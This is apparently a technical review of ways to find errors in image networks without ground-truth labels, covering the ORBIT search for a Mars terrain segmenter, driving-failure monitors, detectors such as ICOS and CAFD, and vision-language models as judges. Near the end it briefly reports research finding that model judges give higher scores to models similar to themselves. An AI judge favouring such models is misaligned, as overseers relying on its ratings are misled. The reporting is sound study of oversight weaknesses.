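The network under test, a DeepLabV3 model, labels each pixel in a photograph of the Martian landscape as soil, sand, bedrock or rock. Attaoui and Pastore trained it on 16,064 photographs from the labelled AI4MARS dataset, as part of a project with the European Space Agency. Its average mIoU on 966 test photographs was only 0.49.

The new test images come from MarsSim, a simulator that renders what a rover would see from a given position and direction. Its pictures look artificial, so ORBIT passes them through a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN is trained as a pair of networks, one making images and the other trying to tell them from real ones. The search then works like this:

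1. Choose 12 rover positions and directions.
2. Render each view and make it realistic with the GAN.
3. Run the network under test and give each image two scores, one standing in for accuracy and one for similarity to the images found so far.
4. Keep the settings with the best scores, then combine and slightly alter them to get new ones.
5. Add an image to an archive if it differs enough from everything there. If it is too similar to an archived image, keep whichever of the two has the lower accuracy score.
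6. Repeat for 100 generations.

Lower is better for both scores, since the tester wants images that are badly segmented and unlike each other. For similarity, let d be the distance in feature space from the new image to the nearest archived one. The score is

$$F_{\text{similarity}} = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if } d < 12 \\ \dfrac{1}{1+d} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The features come from ResNet50, a separate network, and the team based the cut-off on the average distance between random images. An image at a distance of 19 scores 0.05, and one at a distance of 14 scores 0.067.

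The accuracy score depends on the chosen signal. For mirroring, it is the mIoU between the mirrored original mask and the mask for the mirrored image, so strong disagreement gives a low score. An image that is at least 70% sky gets a score of 2, which keeps the search from filling the archive with empty views.

The search algorithm, NSGA-II, ranks one candidate above another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one, rather than adding the scores together. If one image scores 0.4 for accuracy and 0.067 for similarity, and another scores 0.5 and 0.05, neither ranks above the other. When there isn't room for all such candidates, the algorithm keeps those whose scores differ most from the others', so that the selection stays varied.

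ORBIT extends DESIGNATE, a tool that *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024) introduced for simulators that supply ground truth. DESIGNATE runs the same loop but uses the real mIoU as its accuracy score. MarsSim can output the true masks, so the 2025 study could leave them out of ORBIT's accuracy score and use them afterwards to measure how bad the failures were. The study compared ORBIT with DESIGNATE and with a random choice of rover settings.

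### Mirroring found the worst failures

Each method ran ten times. The table's third column shows how often an image from that method had a lower mIoU than a randomly generated one, across all possible pairs, with ties counted as half. These values are calculated from the paper's effect sizes.

| Search guided by | Median mIoU | Worse than a random image | 5th percentile of mIoU | Median distance to nearest other image |
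|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | 0.44 | 69% | 0.08 | 12.9 |
| Noise | 0.48 | 66% | 0.16 | 13.0 |
| Surprise adequacy | 0.50 | 63% | 0.15 | 13.4 |
| Ground truth (DESIGNATE) | 0.50 | 64% | 0.09 | 12.8 |
| Dropout variance | 0.63 | 53% | 0.25 | 12.9 |
| Nothing (random) | 0.64 | 50% | 0.24 | 5.9 |

Three of the four signals led to failures about as severe as those found with the ground truth. Dropout did little better than random. The paper reports dropout's small advantage as statistically significant, but the test treats every image as independent, and images from the same search are related. The difference is also negligible on the paper's scale for effect sizes.

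Mirroring beat the ground truth by a small margin, since an image found through mirroring scored worse than one from DESIGNATE in only 55% of pairs. DESIGNATE minimises the same number that the study uses to score the results, so a perfect search could not lose to a substitute. A search with 12 candidates per generation is far from perfect, however, and this one also has to trade accuracy against variety. The result shows that mirroring is a good guide for this search, but not that it judges masks better than the ground truth does.

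The failures are also less extreme than they look. The untouched network had a median mIoU of 0.44 on both the real test photographs and the images that mirroring found. So the best search found scenes about as difficult for the network as an ordinary photograph of Mars. Random simulated scenes were easier than real ones, perhaps because the GAN produces cleaner boundaries than those in real photographs.

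The last column is of little use for comparing the signals, because all five searches use the same rule for admitting images to the archive. An image normally needs a distance of at least 12 to get in, and the medians are just above that. Random generation has no such rule. Surprise adequacy gave slightly more varied images than the other signals, which makes sense because it measures distance from known activations.

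### Retraining on the failures

A tester might also want failures as training material. The team added the archive from each run to the original training photographs, trained the network for another 100 epochs (passes through the data) and measured its mIoU on the real test photographs:

| Images added | Median | 5th percentile | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.77 |
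| None, only more training | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| Random | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| Dropout variance | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Surprise adequacy | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Noise | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Mirroring | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Ground truth (DESIGNATE) | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.69 |

At the median, the best signals beat random images by only 0.01, and the ground truth beat the signals by 0.03. Attaoui and Pastore put more weight on the worst cases, which is reasonable for a rover. There the signals reached about 0.20 and random images only 0.11. But more training on the old photographs alone reached 0.17, so most of the improvement in the worst cases didn't need any new images. All the retrained networks also got worse on the photographs that the original handled well, with the 75th percentile falling from 0.77 to between 0.63 and 0.69.

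Retraining results differ little between the four signals, so a tester choosing one to select retraining images could reasonably pick whichever takes the fewest resources. The images need labels before they can be used for training, and if the simulator provides no ground truth, the paper proposes that engineers label the whole archive by hand. If engineers only want to know where the network might fail, it suggests clustering the archive and inspecting about five images per cluster.

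### A possible sign error

Dropout may have done poorly because of how its score was defined rather than because of dropout itself. ORBIT prefers images with low accuracy scores, which is right for mirroring and noise, where a low score means disagreement. But the paper defines the dropout score as the variance itself, averaged over all pixels, and the surprise adequacy score as the surprise itself. A search that minimises these would look for images about which the network is certain, or which resemble its training data, when the team wanted the opposite.

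The code may well have reversed the scores, although Attaoui and Pastore don't report this. When one version of the dropout search reached a lower score than another, they said it performed better and suggested greater uncertainty as the reason. This makes sense only if low scores mean high uncertainty.

The reported values don't match the printed formula either, at least if it is applied to class probabilities. The median dropout score was 0.59 with one GAN and 0.51 with another. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so neither their variance nor an average of such variances can exceed 0.25. The software must have used another quantity, such as raw network outputs, or rescaled the result.

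The median surprise adequacy scores were 0.009 and 0.004. Taken literally, scores this low mean the images were almost identical to the training data. The search found worse failures than random generation did, but that doesn't prove the score was reversed. This network also did worse on real photographs than on random simulated scenes, so images closer to the training photographs could have been harder for it.

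The code would show which sign was used, but the public description of the replication package the paper cites, *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (2025), covers DESIGNATE and doesn't mention the four scores. *DESIGNATOR* (Attaoui and Pastore, 2025), a paper on the graphical version of the tool, also describes only the search with ground truth. Until someone checks the sign, the dropout result is poor evidence against dropout, and the surprise result is uncertain for the same reason.

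### Other reasons mirroring may have won

Even with the right sign, dropout would have been at a disadvantage. The study averages its variance over every pixel, a method that ranked last for detecting failed segmentations in the comparison by Guarino and colleagues. For mirroring and noise, the study compares masks using mIoU, which gives every class the same weight and is also how it scores failures. Suppose a rock covers 1% of an image and the network labels the whole image as soil. With two classes, the IoU is 0.99 for soil and 0 for rock, so the mIoU is about 0.5. If the network detects the rock in the mirrored image, the mIoU between the two masks is also about 0.5. A change in dropout variance on that 1% of pixels would hardly affect the average.

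There were also only five dropout passes. For one pixel with normally distributed outputs, a variance estimated from five passes has a standard error of about 70% of the true value, compared with 25% for 32 passes. Averaging over many pixels removes only some of this noise, because every pixel in a pass shares the same switched-off units. More passes would probably help, but the small number of passes alone is unlikely to explain a result so close to random.

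Mirroring and noise also had the advantage of extra training. The original network had not learned to handle mirrored or noisy images, so the team trained it for 20 more epochs on an equal mix of altered and ordinary images, separately for each signal. The team did no extra training for dropout or surprise adequacy. The mirroring score therefore comes from a modified network. A tester who has the model but not its training data couldn't retrain it this way, although many models have already seen mirrored images in training.

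The noise was also strong, with a variance of 0.1. For pixel values from 0 to 1, that is a standard deviation of 0.32, nearly a third of the full range. Even after the extra training, the median mIoU between the masks with and without noise was only 0.17 or 0.18. Almost every image would count as a failure at any ordinary cut-off, but the score could still rank the images usefully.

The logical guarantee behind mirroring explains only part of its success. In the archived images, the median agreement between the two masks was 0.48, which means at least one mask must have an mIoU of 0.74 or less. The measured median was much worse, at 0.44. The search worked because instability and error went together in this network, which had an average mIoU of 0.49 and made many mistakes, both consistent and inconsistent. A stronger network might make more of its remaining mistakes consistently.

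### The version without any ground truth

The comparison so far also used the true masks to generate its images. Its GAN, Pix2PixHD, generates a realistic landscape from the simulator's mask, so the picture and the mask should match. Because a tester without masks can't do this, Attaoui and Pastore repeated the experiment with CycleGAN, which turns the rendered picture into a realistic one without using a mask.

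CycleGAN might leave out a small rock or blur it into the sand. The simulator's mask would then be wrong for the finished picture, and a correct prediction would look like a failure. For this reason the team did not compute mIoU on these images, so there is no measurement of how many real failures the label-free version finds. (Pix2PixHD reduces this risk but can't rule it out, and the scores in the main comparison take its masks on trust.)

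The team could make only indirect comparisons. The accuracy scores were similar with both GANs, except for dropout. To see whether the searches explored the same kinds of scene, the team clustered the simulator's masks for both sets of images, since clusters made from the images themselves tended to reflect colour instead of content. Nearly every cluster contained some images from each GAN. Retraining with the CycleGAN images gave medians of 0.50 or 0.51, much as before. The paper describes no separate labelling for these images, which suggests that the simulator's masks served as training labels after all.

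This is decent evidence that the search still behaves normally without ground truth. We don't know whether mirroring would still find the worst failures, and finding out would require people to label a sample of the archive.

### Comparisons on a simulated car

The rankings look quite different on driving systems. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared dropout and ensembles with two older monitors on DAVE-2, an NVIDIA network that turns a camera image into a steering angle. A failure meant the car left the track in the Udacity driving simulator.

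One of the older monitors, SelfOracle, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder learns from normal driving images, so it rebuilds familiar scenes well and strange ones badly. A large rebuilding error raises the alarm. SelfOracle uses no information from inside the driving network. The other monitor, ThirdEye, does use such information, in the form of maps showing which parts of the image most influence the steering.

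The recordings contain 265 failures of three kinds. Some happened in extreme conditions such as snow at night, some in milder rain, fog or snow, and some in sunshine with networks that had been deliberately trained badly. Grewal and colleagues set the alarm threshold without labelled failures, using only normal drives in sunshine. They fitted a curve to the scores from these drives and chose a threshold that, for example, 1% of normal scores would exceed.

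They then checked for an alarm in the last one, two or three seconds before the car left the track. Each cell below gives the average detection rate, followed by precision:

| Monitor | Extreme conditions | Milder bad weather | Faulty networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 96% / 22% | 83% / 26% | 95% / 63% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% / 42% | 89% / 91% | 92% / 100% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% / 100% | 90% / 91% | 93% / 98% |
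| SelfOracle | 95% / 72% | 84% / 44% | 57% / 65% |
| ThirdEye | 94% / 19% | 75% / 12% | 95% / 43% |

In bad weather, most monitors caught a similar share of the failures and differed mainly in how many false alarms they raised. Ensembles did best overall. In extreme conditions, however, SelfOracle raised fewer false alarms than the ensemble of five and had a higher combined score, 92 against 87, so the paper's conclusion that ensembles outperformed the older monitors under all conditions isn't quite true.

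That combined score, called F3, weights detection much more heavily than precision, on the grounds that a missed crash is worse than a needless warning. By this measure, dropout and SelfOracle are nearly tied across all three kinds of failure, at 76 and 75. The more common F1 score, which weights detection and precision equally, would be about 53 for dropout and 68 for SelfOracle if computed from the same averages. Both scores are valid, but drivers would probably prefer F1 if false warnings came every few minutes.

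The study reports each monitor at its best-performing threshold, which a tester couldn't identify in advance without recorded failures. The paper also gives two conflicting accounts of where it counted false alarms, one saying on normal drives and the other under anomalous conditions. If the second account is correct, it would partly explain the low precision, since high uncertainty in a snowstorm may be justified even if the car stays on the road.

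Dropout's average F3 score fell slightly, from 76 to 74, when the number of passes increased from 32 to 128. With 32 passes, dropout took 13.6 milliseconds per image, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle and 2.5 for the ensemble of five. The ensemble was both better and faster here, but it requires training five networks.

### Faults in the scene and faults in the network

The sharpest contrast in the table is between SelfOracle and dropout. SelfOracle caught 95% of the failures in extreme conditions but 57% of those caused by faulty networks, because a faulty network in sunshine still receives images of a normal road. The rebuilding error stays low until the car drifts so far that the view becomes unusual. SelfOracle's detection rate on these failures fits this explanation, as it rose from 41% three seconds before the failure to 82% in the last second.

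Dropout seems to have the opposite strength, because it did best on faulty networks. Attaoui and Pastore cite this result as a reason to use dropout rather than ensembles for the Mars network. On faulty networks, dropout's F3 score of 90 was close to the 93 of an ensemble of five, but its precision was much lower, at 63% against 100%.

The experiment also may not have measured a faulty network's own uncertainty. The failures came from existing recordings, but Grewal and colleagues had to train new networks to use dropout and ensembles, and they kept only those that could complete several normal laps without leaving the track. The uncertainty scores for the faulty drives therefore appear to come from healthy networks processing images recorded while a faulty one was driving. If so, the experiment shows that a healthy network becomes uncertain when given images from another car that is heading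 off the road. ORBIT tested whether a network's uncertainty reveals its own mistakes, which is harder.

Neither study compares mirroring with an ensemble. The closest comparison comes from tests of MarMot, a driving monitor that Jon Ayerdi and colleagues described in 2023. MarMot checks metamorphic relations while the car is driving and raises an alarm when the steering for the original and altered images doesn't relate as expected. The team compared five relations with SelfOracle, dropout and an ensemble on a small physical car and a simulated one.

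MarMot detected up to 65% of external anomalies, such as fog, on the physical car and up to 54% in simulation. For internal anomalies, such as networks trained on wrong labels, it detected up to 100% and 88%. These are the best results among several settings, so a tester who picks a relation beforehand may do worse. Ayerdi and colleagues found MarMot better than the other monitors or comparable to them. Internal anomalies are probably easier to detect because a badly trained network is likely to treat an image and its altered copy inconsistently, while fog can obscure the road in both versions and make the network wrong in the same way twice.

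The severity of the image damage matters too. *Testing the Trust* (Carannante, 2026) compared medical image segmentation networks that estimate their own uncertainty in different ways. The networks behaved alike on clean or slightly damaged images and differed substantially only under strong damage, where those that had learned uncertainty during training tended to do better. A comparison that uses only easy images could therefore miss large differences between methods.

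### Single images and whole drives

ORBIT scores one image at a time, but the driving studies measure whether an alarm comes at some point before a crash. Pooling frames this way can turn a weak signal into a strong one. Suppose a monitor flags 10% of the frames before a crash and 0.1% of ordinary frames. Its AUROC on single frames is 0.55, which is close to useless. But if any flagged frame in a 20-frame window raises the alarm, the monitor catches 88% of crashes and gives a false alarm in only 2% of ordinary windows, for a window-level AUROC of 0.93.

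The calculation assumes that frames are independent, but neighbouring frames look alike, so the real gain will be smaller. It still shows why a monitor that predicts crashes well may be bad at picking out the wrong predictions in a folder of photographs.

A steering error in one frame may do no harm if the next frame corrects it, so a monitor's correct flag counts as a false alarm when the study counts only crashes. A car can also leave the road through many small errors, none of which would count as a failure on its own.

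ORBIT's ranking of the signals comes from searching, and it may not hold for a tester who has a fixed set of images to sort, because a signal could do well at one task and badly at the other. To sort a fixed set, a signal needs to rank most wrong predictions above most right ones. A search mainly visits images with extreme scores, so if a harmless feature produces those scores, such as an unusual texture made by the GAN, the search will keep returning to images with that feature.

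### What counts as a driving failure

Even on one system and one set of drives, which signal finds the most failures depends on how failure is defined. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined monitors for VAD, a network that plans a car's path. Some used VAD's internal features, and others used simpler information such as the car's motion, planned path and current driving command. The monitors learned from labelled failures, unlike the surrogates above.

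Under one definition, a planned path failed if it was on average more than 2 metres from an expert's over three seconds, or if it led to a collision that the expert's path avoided. Another definition was based on disagreement with the expert about the car's heading. Monitors trained directly on the distance from the expert's path did best with the simple information, and adding the internal features made their results slightly worse.

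The monitors scored well on heading errors overall, but the audit found that all of them were close to guessing within sharp turns, where most of the errors occurred. Heading errors were common in turns and rare elsewhere, so the driving command alone, which indicates little more than whether the car should turn, gave an AUROC of 0.795.

An invented example shows how this happens. A test set has 900 frames on straight roads, with 18 errors, and 100 frames in turns, with 40 errors. A monitor that flags every turn catches 40 of the 58 errors and also flags 60 of the 942 correct predictions. Its AUROC is 0.81, although it doesn't separate errors from correct predictions within turns. The same could happen on Mars if scenes with many rocks were both harder and less stable under mirroring. A tester would learn that rocky scenes are risky, which is useful, but not which rocky scenes the network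 got wrong. Comparing the signals within each kind of scene would show whether they detect individual errors or only the risky kind of scene.

Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) point out in *EvoEye* that a complete driving system can crash because of a mismatch between the modules that perceive, predict, plan and steer, even if no image or network looks abnormal on its own. Their monitor reads messages from all these modules. They tested it on Baidu's Apollo driving system in highway and city simulations, allowing false alarms on 5% of safe frames. In the highway simulations, it detected 37.8 percentage points more of the frames shortly before a collision than the strongest competing monitor, with a median warning time of 4.2 seconds. In the city simulations, the gain was 29.8 percentage points and the median warning time was 2.8 seconds.

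The monitor was trained on simulated collisions, so its advantage may come partly from the training labels and partly from using information from the whole system. A false-alarm rate of 5% per frame is also high for continuous use. At ten frames per second, it would average one false alarm every two seconds, unless the system waited for several flagged frames before reacting.

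## Does combining signals or adding a second model help?

Combining several signals should catch errors that any one of them misses. For example, a model can be confidently wrong about an image and give the same wrong answer when the image is mirrored, but a check of the image's distance from the training data could still flag the error. The simplest way to combine signals is to flag a prediction whenever at least one check fails. Testers can also train a small model to weigh the signals, or use a second vision model to check the first one's output.

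### False alarms add up

Flagging on any failure also collects the false alarms of every check. Suppose ten independent checks each flag 2% of correct predictions. A correct prediction passes all ten with probability 0.98¹⁰, or 0.82, so the combination flags 18% of correct predictions. If each check also catches 20% of errors, a test on 1,000 images with 50 errors looks like this:

| Rule | Errors caught | Correct predictions flagged | Alarms that are real errors |
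|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 20% | 2% | 34% |
| Any of ten fails | 89% | 18% | 20% |
| At least two of ten fail | 62% | 1.6% | 67% |

Requiring two failures looks much better here, but only because the checks are independent. Real checks tend to fail on the same blurry or unusual images. If two checks always fail together, the second adds no information.

### Rules from three sources

Guerriero, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing operational accuracy of CNN-based image classifiers using an oracle surrogate*, built a tool on the any-failure rule. ICOS (Image Classification Oracle Surrogate) checks each prediction against "likely invariants", properties that correct predictions should have. These come from three sources:

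- **Input data.** People write rules based on where the images come from. A camera pointed at a garden shouldn't see an airplane, so ICOS flags that answer.
- **Training data.** An algorithm builds decision trees from the training images. Each branch becomes a rule, such as "if these pixels are dark and those are light, the digit is a 1".
- **The classifier.** A random forest, which is a group of decision trees, learns from labelled validation images which patterns of class probabilities go with correct predictions.

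The team tested ICOS on twelve networks, three for each of four datasets. They compared it with SelfChecker, the tool that looks for conflicts between a network's layers and its output, and with cross-referencing, which here meant a majority vote among the three networks. Except on ImageNet, SelfChecker's figures are the same as in the comparison with PAOC. Each cell gives the share of errors caught and then the share of correct predictions flagged:

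| Images | ICOS | SelfChecker | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 76–78% / 1% | 72–84% / 1–10% | 36–50% / under 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 61–69% / 22–29% | 79–83% / 25–35% | 36–43% / 3–4% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 78–84% / 36–46% | 81–84% / 26–45% | 35–38% / 4–5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78–82% / 22–28% | 87–89% / 19–31% | 29–42% / 2–4% |

The vote missed most errors, but its alarms were more reliable than those of ICOS. On the nine networks for the harder datasets, the paper's F1 scores imply that 67–87% of the vote's alarms were real errors, against 55–68% for ICOS. Guerriero and colleagues attribute the misses to shared training data, which makes the networks likely to agree even when they are wrong.

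The experiment favoured the hand-written rules. For digits, these rules assumed that images arrive through three separate forms, one for 0, 3, 6, 8 and 9, another for 1, 4 and 7, and a third for 2 and 5. The dataset has no such forms, so the team must have sorted the images by their true labels, which gives ICOS partial information about those labels. The automatic rules alone caught only 13% of the errors on digits, but 58–72% on the other datasets.

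ICOS normally keeps only training-data rules that are at least 99% reliable on the training images and apply to enough of them. Keeping every rule raised the detection rate by about a quarter on average, but it also raised the false-alarm rate almost fifteenfold on digits, to roughly 12%. The reported increases imply false-alarm rates of about 80–90% on the other datasets, where ICOS was flagging nearly everything.

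The team also tested what they call label shift. The term usually means a change in how common each class is, but here they swapped the labels of two digits in a network's training data, so that it learned to mistake each digit for the other. When they swapped 2 and 7, ICOS estimated the network's accuracy better than SelfChecker did, because its hand-written rules put those digits in different groups. Both tools did badly when they swapped 6 and 8, which share a group. When they swapped 5 and 6, ICOS did well only with the version of its rules that separates those two digits. The rules therefore protect only against confusions between digits that they place in different groups.

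### Running the tools on other data

Published detection rates may not carry over to a different network. Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, tried to rerun SelfChecker and DeepInfer, a tool that works backwards through a network's layers to derive conditions its inputs should meet. They also adapted Prophecy, which trains decision trees on a network's internal activations to predict whether its output is right.

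SelfChecker nearly matched its published results on the one network supplied with it, catching 64% of errors on CIFAR-10 and flagging 3% of correct predictions. In the ICOS study, also on CIFAR-10, it caught about 80% of errors but flagged 25–35% of correct predictions. The networks in that study were less accurate and were trained on fewer images, and either difference might explain the gap. Still, a tester relying on the first result would have underestimated the false-alarm rate by a factor of about ten.

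DeepInfer was designed for tables of numbers, such as bank customers' records, and the researchers reproduced its published results on two of its four datasets. For the other two, the supplied scripts left out part of the code or read precomputed values from a file. DeepInfer crashed on images and SelfChecker on tables until the researchers modified them, while Prophecy ran on both.

The team then compared all three on the CIFAR-10 network, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing:

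$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

True positives (TP) are wrong predictions that the tool flags, and false negatives (FN) are wrong predictions that it passes. False positives (FP) are correct predictions that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are correct predictions that it passes. SelfChecker scored 0.68, DeepInfer 0.62 and Prophecy 0.06. Pinconschi and colleagues conclude that DeepInfer did best on average across tables and images.

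That conclusion needs checking, because DeepInfer's counts imply that the CIFAR-10 network made 4,401 errors, when it made 1,955. The true positives and true negatives total 8,045, exactly the number of predictions the network got right, and the false positives and false negatives total 1,955, the number it got wrong. If the table mixes up the categories in the way these totals suggest, DeepInfer's MCC on images would be only about 0.2.

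Prophecy scored low because the network was highly accurate on its training images, which left few errors to learn from. Training Prophecy on a balanced set of right and wrong predictions raised its MCC to 0.50. SelfChecker took about 55 minutes in total, while the other two each took less than three.

### Training a detector on several signals

A trained detector can give each signal its own weight, so a weak warning doesn't count as much as a strong one. CAFD (Concept-Aware Fault Detection), which Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026) present in *CAFD*, does this with logistic regression. It multiplies each signal $x_j$ by a learned weight $w_j$, adds the results to a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability:

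$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_j w_j x_j)}}$$

CAFD trains its detector on the tested network's own training images, whose existing labels show which ones the network gets wrong. The detector's signals include the network's raw outputs and class probabilities, an uncertainty score, and how strongly the labels of nearby training images support the prediction.

The new signal uses concepts from CLIP, a vision-language model that matches pictures with text. CAFD finds the ten phrases, or concepts, that best fit an image and looks up how often the network failed on training images that match each one. If 400 training images match "snow" and the network misclassifies 60 of them, the failure ratio for snow is 0.15.

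To save time, CAFD uses a linear formula to convert the tested network's own features into approximate CLIP features instead of running CLIP on every test image. But an object that barely affects the network's features may then also be missing from the concepts.

The evaluation counts distinct faults, using the groups of similar mistakes that Aghababaeyan and colleagues introduced. These are the approximate numbers that a tester would find by inspecting the top-ranked 1% of each test set:

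| Test set | Images inspected | CAFD | Best other method | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 75 | 68 | 55 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 78 | 68 | 65 |
| ImageNet | 500 | 405 | 380 | 370 |

The paper reports CAFD's gains over the best other method as 22%, 31% and 21%. These are shares of the remaining gap to a perfect score, so going from 0.68 to 0.75 counts as 22% because it closes 0.07 of the missing 0.32. That increase means seven more faults in 100 images. CAFD still came first on all three datasets at all six budgets, from 1% to 12% of the test set, while the runner-up varied.

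CAFD took about 14 minutes to rank the 50,000 ImageNet test images, compared with under two minutes for softmax confidence, but this is still much less time than human labelling would take. The experiments don't show whether the learned weights work on unfamiliar images, because they used standard test sets that resemble the training data. A concept such as snow can't get a useful failure ratio if no training images contain it. The experiments also evaluated ranking, so they don't show how many false alarms CAFD would raise with a fixed threshold.

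### Vision-language models as judges

A general-purpose model can also judge an outcome directly. *VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) showed 1,032 videos of simulated robot arms to two vision-language models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether the robot had completed its task. The robot had succeeded in half of the videos.

The paper's precision and recall treat success as the class to detect. A "false positive" is therefore a failed run that the judge passed. The last two columns convert the results into the share of failures caught and the share of successes wrongly flagged:

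| Task | Judge | Precision | Recall | Failures caught | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object near another | GPT-4.1 | 84% | 25% | 95% | 75% |
| | Gemini | 56% | 73% | 43% | 27% |
| Pick up an object | GPT-4.1 | 78% | 54% | 84% | 46% |
| | Gemini | 61% | 84% | 46% | 16% |
| Put an object in something | GPT-4.1 | 98% | 74% | 98% | 26% |
| | Gemini | 78% | 65% | 82% | 35% |
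| Put an object on something | GPT-4.1 | 96% | 75% | 97% | 25% |
| | Gemini | 67% | 87% | 58% | 13% |

GPT-4.1 was a useful judge on the last two tasks. Its yes-or-no verdicts would give an AUROC of about 0.86, compared with 0.60 for the metamorphic relations that Valle and colleagues tested on other simulated robot runs. But GPT-4.1 rejected three quarters of the successful attempts to move one object near another, and Gemini passed more than half of the failures on two tasks.

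If only one run in twenty failed, instead of half, about 17% of GPT-4.1's alarms on the last task would be real.

The judges often passed a robot that almost completed the task or made the right movement without the right result. In one example, the robot put a can of Coca-Cola in the basket instead of the Pepsi named in the instruction. In a small earlier trial, four open models labeled every video a success. Both models in the main test date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

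The judges' uncertainty poorly predicted their mistakes. On average, GPT-4.1 assigned a probability of 0.98–0.99 to its verdict on success or failure, and Gemini assigned at least 0.9999. Saurabh and colleagues measured the rank correlation between uncertainty and error, counting errors in both the verdict and a rating of how well the robot moved. It ranged from −0.02 to 0.22 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.05 to 0.31 for Gemini. Sending only the least certain verdicts to a person would therefore miss many mistakes. Judging a video costs about 3 cents and takes about 7 seconds, so it may make more sense to have people check a random sample.

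A judge can be more dependable when its task is easier. *VLTest* (2026), a method for testing vision-language models, alters an input with a known answer. A judge first checks whether the altered input still has the same answer, without seeing the tested model's output. It then checks separately whether that output is correct, and it can abstain at either step. The judge doesn't have to solve the problem from scratch, but the method requires a reference answer, which an image collected in the field doesn't have.

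Other researchers use several models as judges. In *VIGOR* (2026), three vision-language models choose among candidate masks for an image, and the system accepts a mask only if at least two choose it. The paper reports agreement scores of only 0.32 and 0.27 for two of the pairs. It interprets this as a sign that the judges complement one another, but it could equally mean that they often choose badly. If 0.32 is the plain share of identical choices, that pair disagreed 68% of the time, so where only one mask is right, the two judges' average error rate must be at least 34%.

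In *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), one model labels the data, a model acting as judge looks for likely mistakes, and people review the most suspicious cases. This can save labelling time, but people never see the wrong labels that the judge misses.

### When two models make the same mistake

High agreement can be misleading too. Let two models each be wrong on a share p of images, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The probability that both are wrong on the same image is then

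$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p^2 + \rho\, p(1-p)$$

With an error rate of 5% and 10,000 images, a correlation of 0.6 makes a large difference:

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 9,025 | 9,310 |
| Only the first model wrong | 475 | 190 |
| Only the second model wrong | 475 | 190 |
| Both wrong | 25 | 310 |

Suppose there are only two classes, so the models always give the same answer when both are wrong. Comparing them then reveals 475 of the first model's 500 errors if errors are independent, but only 190 if they are correlated. When the models agree, the chance that they are wrong falls from 5% to 0.3% with independent errors, but only to 3.2% with correlated ones. With more classes, the models can give different wrong answers, so comparing them also reveals some of the errors they share.

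A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for small networks. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained pairs of them on handwritten letters and CIFAR-10. The correlation was 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for CIFAR-10 when both networks learned from the same images, and fell to about 0.58 and 0.65 when they learned from separate images. Giving the two networks different architectures or starting weights barely changed the correlation.

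The correlation was also strongest on the images where the networks were most confident. With images sorted by the two networks' combined uncertainty, it was 0.99 or higher in the most confident eighth and between 0.23 and 0.45 in the least confident eighth. The pattern matters more than the exact figure, because there are few errors among the most confident predictions and some of those may be due to wrong labels. A second network helped least with confident mistakes, where help would be most valuable because uncertainty scores miss them too. Ensembles used as an uncertainty signal have the same weakness.

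In a recent test of object detectors, adding a second model helped more when its design differed from the first. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran seven detectors on images from the CARLA driving simulator. YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, two versions of the same family, were both wrong on an average of 14.5% of the objects in an image, counting false detections as well as missed objects. The less similar FCOS and SSD were both wrong on 7.1%. If the errors had been independent, the individual error rates imply that both models in either pair would have been wrong on only about 4%. Even with five different detectors, all five were wrong on 4.4%.

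Ordinary programs also have correlated failures, even when they are designed separately, which limits Weyuker's idea of checking a program against a second one. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes this correlation as a robust finding, repeated in experiments sponsored by NASA, the nuclear industry and others.

Large panels of language models also make correlated errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one text follows from another, and found them worth about two independent votes. A common formula for the effective number of votes is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges, a correlation of 0.44 gives about two effective votes.

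A more accurate judge isn't necessarily more independent of the model it tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend, and that judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. A vision-language model that judges a similar model may therefore accept that model's errors as correct.

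Flip tests are also more likely to miss mistakes that many models share. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) checked whether models repeated their wrong answers to unaltered images after the images were changed. In one set of conditions, models repeated 61% of the wrong answers shared by at least three quarters of the models from other families, but 27% of those shared by at most a quarter. In a second set, the figures were 19% and 6%. Flip tests and second models thus tend to miss some of the same errors, so combining them catches fewer errors than their separate detection rates suggest. Some of these errors may be correct answers marked against a wrong label, as in Guo's study of ImageNet.

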